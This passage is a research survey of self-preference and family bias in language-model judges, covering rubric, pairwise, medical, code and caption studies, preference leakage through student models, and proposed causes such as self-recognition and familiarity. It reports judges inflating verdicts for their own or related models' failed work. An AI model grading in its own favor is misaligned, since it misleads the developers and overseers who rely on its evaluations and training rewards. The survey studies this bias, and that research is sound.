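Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. The 541 prompts in IFEval contain instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench asks for computer programs, and the researchers treated each hidden test of a program as a criterion, for a total of 5,685 tests on 177 problems. The measure is

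ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own answers / average false-positive rate on unrelated models' answers

The false-positive rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. The ratio's denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1, however lenient it is.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for only two. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its own answers had failed only 32 instructions, 7 of which it wrongly passed as a judge. The 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so the result is compatible with no self-preference.

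The effect was much clearer on code:

| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
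| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high largely because it is good at catching other models' mistakes. It still wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38%). Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the same share of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it also accepted 22% of unrelated models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 1.3, passed more than three quarters of its own failures. For a developer who wants a model to grade its own code, the absolute rates are more useful than the ratio, since a judge with a low ratio can still accept most wrong answers. Because GPT-5 fails few tests, wrongly passing its own failures adds only about two percentage points to its overall pass rate.

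The 95% interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated it as if the tests were independent, but one faulty program can fail many tests for the same reason.

### Are a strong model's mistakes harder to catch?

GPT-5's failures may be subtler than those of weaker models, which would raise its ratio without any favoritism. To check this, Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5 and one comparison model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against gpt-oss-120b and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B. They also grouped programs by how often all 12 judges got them right. In the four groups they highlight, GPT-5's ratio was 13.7, 14.7, 7.4 and, for the easiest programs, zero. Difficulty explains part of the original ratio of 20, but GPT-5 is still far more lenient to its own code in the harder groups.

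The result for gpt-oss-120b is weaker. Its ratio of 6.0 fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two harder groups, and neither is clearly above 1.

Even these checks cannot separate favoritism from a repeated mistake. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, and GPT-5 may overlook the bug in its own program because it misunderstands the problem the same way when judging as it did when writing. A model trained on GPT-5's verdicts could be rewarded for that bug whether the cause is favoritism or a repeated mistake.

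Pombal and colleagues also combined the largest judge from each of the five families into a panel that decided by majority vote. On code, the panel lowered the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.2 to 4.2, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. Because GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, the panel marks a failed test as passed only if at least two other judges also get it wrong. The ratio for GPT-5 was still 4.2, which suggests that some of its mistakes are hard for other judges to catch too. On IFEval, the panel did not reduce the ratio by a statistically significant amount for any of its members.

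### Medical answers and pairwise comparison

HealthBench, the third benchmark, consists of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria, many of them subjective. A program can't check these criteria, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. The ratios ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which was stricter with its own answers, to 1.54 for GPT-5. Adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5's scores for its own answers were about 4.6 points too high out of 100, and those of the small Gemma 3 4B were 10.9 points too high.

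These figures may be too low, because the reference vote includes models from the judge's own family. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.00 to 1.26. Self-preference was stronger on some topics, including emergency referrals and communication. It was also slightly stronger on criteria that describe a fault than on criteria that describe a merit.

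Pombal and colleagues also compared forms of judging on IFEval, using only the models with public weights. Self-preference was significantly stronger when the judge compared two answers than when it checked criteria. Giving one overall score led to about as little self-preference as checking criteria. They suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to identify its own answer. Errors also tend to be milder when the judge checks criteria. When it overrated its own answer in a pair it should have lost, the result was a tie rather than a win in at least 88% of cases.

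### The sceptical case

Most of the self-preference measured in pairwise studies may come from poor judging, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They repeated four earlier studies, including the two by the Chen groups, and added a control. They start from questions where the judge's answer is worse than a reference answer. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and have the judge compare again:

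excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

A judge that cannot answer a question often cannot recognize the right answer either, so its choice may be close to random. It will then pick its own worse answer about half the time, but it will do the same for anyone else's. On AlpacaEval, for example, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8%, and its excess was −0.2 points. This supports the view that its DBG score of 41.7 mostly reflects poor judging.

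Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference and left 10.4%. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge | Task | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
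| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Factual questions (MMLU) | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues do not deny that self-preference exists, and some of their results support it. On factual questions, the excess in the Qwen2.5 family rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. Averaging in small models and models that undervalue their own answers makes the effect look smaller than it is in the large models. Some of the figures are uncertain, however. Qwen2.5-72B's result on mathematics, for example, comes from only 20 problems.

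The control may also remove some real favoritism. The matching rule does not exclude replacement answers from other models in the judge's family. If a Qwen judge favors all Qwen models, some of that favoritism will count as part of the baseline.

Defenders can also point to the rubric study. Its ratio compares how a judge treats its own failures with how it treats other models' failures, as the sceptics ask, and GPT-5 still showed self-preference on code. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models, so their average of 10.4% may not apply to newer ones.

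The remaining excess could come from a judge repeating its own mistakes. If that were the whole explanation, a judge should favor the same wrong result equally when it comes from another model. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacement answers with the same wrong result as the judge's. Their findings held, though with wider margins of error. This only partly addresses the problem, because the working that leads to the result could still differ.

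Harmful rates reported without the control are not enough to show favoritism. Random verdicts only slow training, whereas an excess of verdicts for the judge's own answers steadily favors one kind of answer. The evidence for such an excess is good for some large models and weak or absent for many others.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and least often when they had been trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning when they used the added control, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning.

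In the rubric study, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Reasoning can make a judge more accurate without making it more even-handed, because the ratio rises if the judge's mistakes in its own favor fall by a smaller percentage than its mistakes about other models.

### Models that undervalue themselves

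Some judges are biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders. Its self-preference score is the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times, minus the same share for an arbitrarily chosen answer in pairs where neither answer was its own.

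Eight models favored themselves, nine undervalued themselves, and three were close to zero.

| Model | Own answer picked twice | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −0.102 |
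| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

A judge can have a self-preference score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped, so we can't tell from its verdicts whether it favors its own.

Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove a judge's general preferences, such as for long answers, but it does this poorly. Because the chosen answer is arbitrary, the baseline is roughly half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. It therefore corrects for verdicts that change between the two orders, but not for a preference that the judge's own answers happen to satisfy or fail to satisfy. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have preferred a style that it did not use. The match in quality is also rough, since the two scoring models' scores differed by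 more than 0.25 on about half of the answers.

Whether a judge overrates or underrates its own answers can depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated its own answers on these open-ended prompts, but it was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick was strict with its own medical answers and lenient with its own code. As with position bias, a result on one kind of task does not carry over to another.

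### Tests that name the author

Developers have also tested their models for self-favoring, usually by telling the model which option is its own. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that generates such tests automatically. In one example, a model has to choose the best of several similar abstracts for a research paper, one of which is labeled as written by that model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored itself least among four Claude models, which matches the result of an earlier Anthropic test. More reasoning reduced self-favoring in Claude Sonnet 4, mainly because the model more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

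In a wider comparison of 16 models, Anthropic reports how often conversations showed strong signs of each of four behaviors, including self-favoring. The share for self-favoring was somewhere between 42% and 74% for Kimi K2 Thinking and between 43% and 70% for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and scored the results, so the comparison of Claude with other developers' models depends on a Claude judge.

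Kimi K2 Thinking undervalued its own answers in the test by Yang and colleagues, which did not show who wrote each answer. The lack of labels may explain why this result differs from the result with labels. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told some models that they were a different model, and those models favored the identity they had been given rather than their real one. A judge used in training normally sees answers without names, so tests with labels are a poor guide to how it will reward them.

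Favoritism toward a company is a separate question. *The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding agents from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, as code reviewers. Neither rated its own company's code more favorably.

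## Do judges favor related models and models trained on their text?

A developer can avoid self-preference by choosing a judge that wrote none of the answers, but that judge may be related to a model that did. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three relations between two models:

- They are the same model.
- One descends from the other, because a developer trained the older model further or trained a new model on its output.
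- They belong to the same family, such as two sizes or versions of GPT, and share an architecture and much of their training data.

Models can be related even when their names don't show it. If a developer trains a Mistral model on answers by GPT-4o, the new model partly descends from GPT-4o. Li and colleagues call such a model GPT-4o's student. Preference leakage occurs when a judge gives inflated scores to its own student or to the student of a related model.

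### Favoritism within families

The rubric study by Pombal and colleagues also measured how often judges wrongly pass their relatives' failures. On code, GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to pass a test that gpt-oss-120b had failed as one that an unrelated model had failed. When gpt-oss-120b was the judge, its ratio was 9.0 for GPT-5's code and 6.0 for its own. The ratios were 1.6 and 1.7 for the two Claude judges and about 1 for the two larger Gemma judges. On medical answers, GPT-5's family ratio was 1.4, but the Claude and Llama judges were stricter with their relatives than with other models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their relatives as well as themselves.

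Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four families of open models in a design where no judge graded its own answers. A judge from each family compared answers from all four families to 194 open-ended prompts, in both orders. The obvious measure is a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others, but differences in quality distort it, as they distort the simplest measure of self-preference. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% support and the other families' answers 50.1% on average, so it looks unbiased. The other three judges, however, gave the same Yi answers only 42.1%. Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the answers fixed and change the judge:

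lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

| Family | Own family's judge | Other three judges | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The obvious measure would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points, but most of that reflects the quality of Qwen's answers. Human labels support the corrected result, since adding them to the statistical model barely changed the family effect on 248 pairs where two annotators agreed.

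The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The average lift is 6.7 points, but it falls to 3.7 without the Qwen judge, and it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 across 72 versions of the analysis. The judges also reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Those pairs count as ties, which can hide favoritism.

Other studies are less consistent. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison and reports lifts of 3.8 points for a Gemma judge and 2.6 for a Llama judge, but −2.8 for a Qwen judge. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 score explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On task accuracy, each judge scored its own family's model 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did. On the quality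 of the descriptions, GPT-5.4 scored its own work lower than Gemini did (0.48 versus 0.58).

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each judge ranked eight medical answers, including its own and one from another model in its family. On average, judges placed those two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. The average would be the same if judges raised only their own answers, by 2.54 positions, so the result cannot separate family favoritism from self-preference.

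### The preference leakage experiment

Li and colleagues tested whether a judge favors models trained on its text. They collected answers to the same 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B to imitate each model's answers separately, producing six student models. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training often uses text from other models.

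The three generators then served as judges. They compared students of the same base model on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805). For generators A and B,

leakage score = ½ × [(W_A − M_A) / M_A + (W_B − M_B) / M_B]

where W_A is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and M_A is the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. W_B and M_B are the same quantities for B.

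On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins and Gemini's student 44.9%. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8% and its own 63.2%. The two judges' average for GPT-4o's student is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points higher, or 19.9% of the average. Their average for Gemini's student is 54.05%, and Gemini's figure is also 9.15 points higher, or 16.9% of the average. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points.

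| Student | Generators and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
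| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 largely agreed about each other's students, which could mean that neither favored its own student or that they shared a preference. The score measures only how far two judges disagree in their own students' favor. If both gave GPT-4o's student the same undeserved bonus, their win rates would match and the score would be zero.

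Compared with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 questions, Gemini favored its own students most and Llama 3.3 favored its own least. Llama's score was also near zero when Li and colleagues paired it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at −3.5% for Mistral students and 0.9% for Qwen students. Claude's scores were between 10% and 15% when it was paired with GPT-4o or Gemini.

The results were stable when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment, but changed with the wording of the judge's instructions. A new prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the score for GPT-4o and Llama from −1.5% to 4.5%, so differences of a few points mean little. The effect also appeared in Chinese, and was smaller on mathematics than on programming and writing. Within each family of students, smaller models usually had higher scores. Li and colleagues suggest that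 a small student learns mainly the features that recur most often, such as format.

### Relation, training method and amount of text

Li and colleagues ran further tests on Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini as the two sources of preference.

| What the student learned from | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own text | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Text by the judge's student, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
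| Text by the judge's student, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Text by a close relative of the judge | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Text by a more distant relative | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between two answers (DPO) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of the judge's answers as examples, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

In those tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's text wrote new answers, and a fresh Mistral model was then trained on those answers. The judge favored the second model almost as much as the first, even though the second was never trained on the judge's own writing.

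Belonging to the same model family had a weaker effect. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 8.9%. It fell to 2.8% when the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to greater differences in architecture and training data. But the older models are also weaker judges, and more random verdicts would lower the score even if the favoritism stayed the same.

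DPO produced much less leakage than imitation, but the two tests also used different training material, so they don't show whether DPO would leak less if both methods used the judge's text. In the DPO test, the student first learned from human-written data and then wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between them. Because the student learned from the judge's verdicts without imitating its text, this test is the closest to the training that concerns alignment developers. The 7.7% on Arena-Hard suggests that verdicts alone can move a model toward the judge's preferences, though the 2.7% on AlpacaEval is too small to add much support.

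Real training data usually come from several sources. Li and colleagues replaced part of the 30,000 answers with human-written text or with text from various other models, leaving the judge's share at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. Leakage rose with that share, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

### Do judges recognize their students?

Judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers. Li and colleagues showed each judge two answers and asked which came from its student. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 3.3 29.8%, while guessing would give 50%. When the judges saw one answer at a time and had to say whether their student wrote it, GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, Gemini 53.2% and Llama 3.3 41.8%, again near or below chance.

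The answers nevertheless carried traces of their source. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to identify which of the three students wrote each answer, and it was correct 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A judge can therefore respond to these traces without being able to identify their source, so asking it whether it has a conflict of interest would not reveal the problem.

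Li and colleagues also looked for leakage in public rankings by comparing AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with LMArena, which ranks models by human votes. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on the output of GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher under GPT-4 than under human voters. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. With so few models, these differences are not strong evidence of leakage in practice.

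### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can resemble each other without any known relation. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure resemblance by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

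Suppose two models each answer 60% of ten-option questions correctly and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong options. By chance, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.4 × 0.4 / 9 = 1.8%, so they would agree on about 37.8%. If they actually agree on 55%, their similarity is (0.55 − 0.378) / (1 − 0.378), or about 0.28. A value of zero means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options.

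Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro test, both as multiple-choice questions, to measure similarity, and in free text. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant.

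One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%.

As with self-preference, shared mistakes can produce this result even if the judge doesn't favor the other model's style. The finding is also a correlation, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

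Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Shared mistakes also weaken panels of judges. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

### Family patterns among multimodal judges

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relations extend to models that process images. Twelve such models each captioned 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores. The researchers adjusted the average scores for each judge's leniency and then for the general quality of each model's captions. A positive adjusted average means that a judge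 rated a model's captions higher than the other judges' scores would suggest.

All 12 models favored their own captions. Four models built on Qwen language models also tended to favor one another's captions, doing so in 9 of the 12 pairings of judge and caption writer. These four come from more than one developer and include Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the Allen Institute's Molmo-7B-D. The pattern is only suggestive, since 9 or more pairings would show it about 7% of the time if each were a coin toss.

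LLaVA-1.5 favored two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. A more specific explanation may be that both were developed using earlier LLaVA models. LLaVA-NeXT reuses a trained component and training data from LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions generated by a LLaVA-NeXT model.

These values show relative preference, not its size in points. The adjustment sets each model's average over the judges to zero, so some judges must appear to favor it and others to disfavor it. It also divides by the spread of the judges' scores, so a small difference can look large when the judges otherwise agree.

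### What counts as a family?

Studies usually group models by name or developer, but neither reliably shows how models are related. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on text from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron-Cascade 2 is a modified Qwen model. Li and colleagues' student models had Mistral and Qwen names, but GPT-4o and Gemini favored them. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar data or through distillation, which is training on another model's output. They leave open how to measure how closely models are related.

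If some of the models counted as unrelated in the rubric study were trained on the judge's text, the judge may be lenient to them too. That would lower the judge's family ratio and make its favoritism look smaller than it is.

Undisclosed training details make the cause of a preference hard to establish. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favored each other, but could not determine why, because OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data or detailed architecture. Shared training text or similar design could explain the result. Li and colleagues struggled to extend their leaderboard test because developers have publicly documented few cases of one model learning from another.

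Without knowing what any of the models trained on, a developer can still measure whether two of them make the same mistakes, or compare several judges on the same answers. Comparing judges works best when the other judges are unrelated to the model under test, which outsiders usually cannot confirm. If every judge learned from the same source, they may all equally favor other models that learned from it, and the test will find no difference between the judges.

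## Why do judges favor text that resembles their own?

Researchers have proposed that a judge may favor its own and similar text because it recognizes its own writing, prefers text that it finds predictable, makes the same mistakes as the writer, or reacts to a label that names the author. The cause matters for training because only some of these would reward any model that writes like the judge. The causes are hard to separate because most experiments change more than one at once.

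### Self-recognition

If a judge favors its own answers because it recognizes them, then making it better at recognizing them should strengthen its self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and human writers. They showed a model two summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, and the effect carried over to a second collection of articles.

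Judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before fine-tuning, so better writing probably doesn't explain the fine-tuned models' self-preference. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, as a control. These models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and self-preference. A third factor could still explain why the two rise together. Both scores average the model's confidence in its choices, and fine-tuning for recognition made the models more confident. That would raise both scores for a model that already leaned slightly toward its own summaries on both questions. Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support, but don't fully validate, the claim that recognition causes self-preference.

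The original study also had no independent measure of which summaries were better. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using GPT-5 to judge quality, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This undermines the original evidence of self-preference more than it does the fine-tuning result.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the text instead of the judge. Their judges compared answers to questions about long passages, each with a chosen option and a short explanation. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63. The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters found no difference in quality, but the judges picked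 the rival's correct answer more often. The results for four of the judges were:

| Judge | Recognized its own answer, before and after | Picked the rival's correct answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3%, 7.1% | 26.8%, 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0%, 65.9% | 28.8%, 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.2%, 72.9% | 28.3%, 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2%, 42.8% | 60.6%, 63.9% |

Mahbub and Feng take the joint decline as support for self-recognition, but the table also contains evidence against it. Mistral Small almost never identified its own answer, yet it stuck to its wrong answers about as often as gpt-oss-20b, which usually identified its own. Mistral Small also improved most after the synonym replacement, although its recognition hardly changed.

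In a second experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Recognition and self-preference both rose, although the researchers had expected self-preference to fall once the difference in style was gone. They conclude that the judge then chose the answer it agreed with.

This result complicates every test that asks a judge to identify its own answers, since the judge may be claiming answers it agrees with. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each program or text. When the judges recognized a program as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed as they were for unrelated models' programs. When they didn't recognize their own program, they were 0.72 times as likely. The difference could arise because judges favor programs they recognize, or because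 a judge that overlooks a bug thinks the program looks right and therefore claims it.

Recognition also cannot explain preference leakage well, since the judges could not reliably identify their students' answers.

### Familiar text

A judge may favor text that it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. For a text of N words, to which the model gives the probabilities p₁ to p_N in turn,

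perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gives the three words of "Boil six minutes" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the words were as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. If the text begins with "Simmer" instead, and the model gives that word a probability of 1/16 and leaves the other two unchanged, the perplexity is 8. (Real models work with tokens, which are often parts of words.) A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it writes by choosing words it finds probable.

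*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared judges' choices with human votes on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, grouped by their difference in perplexity. Four of six open models favored the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Llama 2 and newer Llama models also reacted to perplexity more than people did.

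If familiarity is the whole cause, self-preference is a special case of a preference for predictable text. Familiarity would also explain preference leakage, since the students' text resembles the judge's own. The effect of synonym replacement is consistent with this explanation too, since changing "Boil" to "Simmer" makes the text less predictable without changing its author.

The evidence is only correlational, however. Predictable text may also be clearer or more conventional, and a judge may value those qualities more than human voters do. Wataoka and colleagues also could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of their eight judges. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other answer. In one example, GPT-4 chose its own list of blue items, which began with a remark that it could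 not see the user's surroundings, over a list without the remark. The researchers suggest that a model like GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies, which is different from rewarding predictable wording.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference disappears among texts that the judge finds similarly familiar. A self-preference ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In the most predictable quarter of the programs, the ratio was still 1.48. It was 1.03 on medical answers and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore may not explain the effect on code, although the judge's own programs could have been more predictable than the others within that quarter.

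The paraphrasing experiment is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Judges should choose a rival answer more often when it is in their own words, because the wording is more familiar to them, but they chose it less often.

### Shared mistakes

If judges simply overlook mistakes they would have made themselves, they should accept the same wrong answer from any model, in any style. They should also mark down correct answers that contradict their own mistakes.

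*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used judges' answers as the key for multiple-choice tests and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones. Under such a key, a model gains credit for mistakes it shares with the judge and loses credit for correct answers where the judge was wrong. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 questions, and the model is right on 8 that the judge got wrong, the model scores 60 − 8 + 12 = 64. A stronger model with 90 correct answers might share only 4 mistakes with the judge and lose credit for 14 correct answers, so it would score 90 − 14 + 4 = 80. The judges in this design rely entirely on their own answers, whereas a judge that reads an explanation might change its mind.

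Studies disagree on whether judges from the same family are more likely to share such mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on several sets of preference data and found that their errors were about as correlated across providers as within them. If that holds generally, shared mistakes are common but cannot explain why a judge favors its own family in particular.

Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for poor judging to the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng used. Llama 4 Scout still picked its own wrong answers 6.5 points more often than other models' wrong answers, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B picked their own 7.6 and 6.5 points less often.

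Wording also influences judges, and in some it can outweigh agreement on the result. Mahbub and Feng paired the judge's wrong option with the rival's explanation, and the rival's correct option with an explanation by the judge. The three larger judges became more willing to pick the correct option, even though it contradicted their original answer, while the two smaller judges became less accurate.

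### Style and training data

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues varied two factors that could make a judge's own answers stand out and measured the effect on their DBG score.

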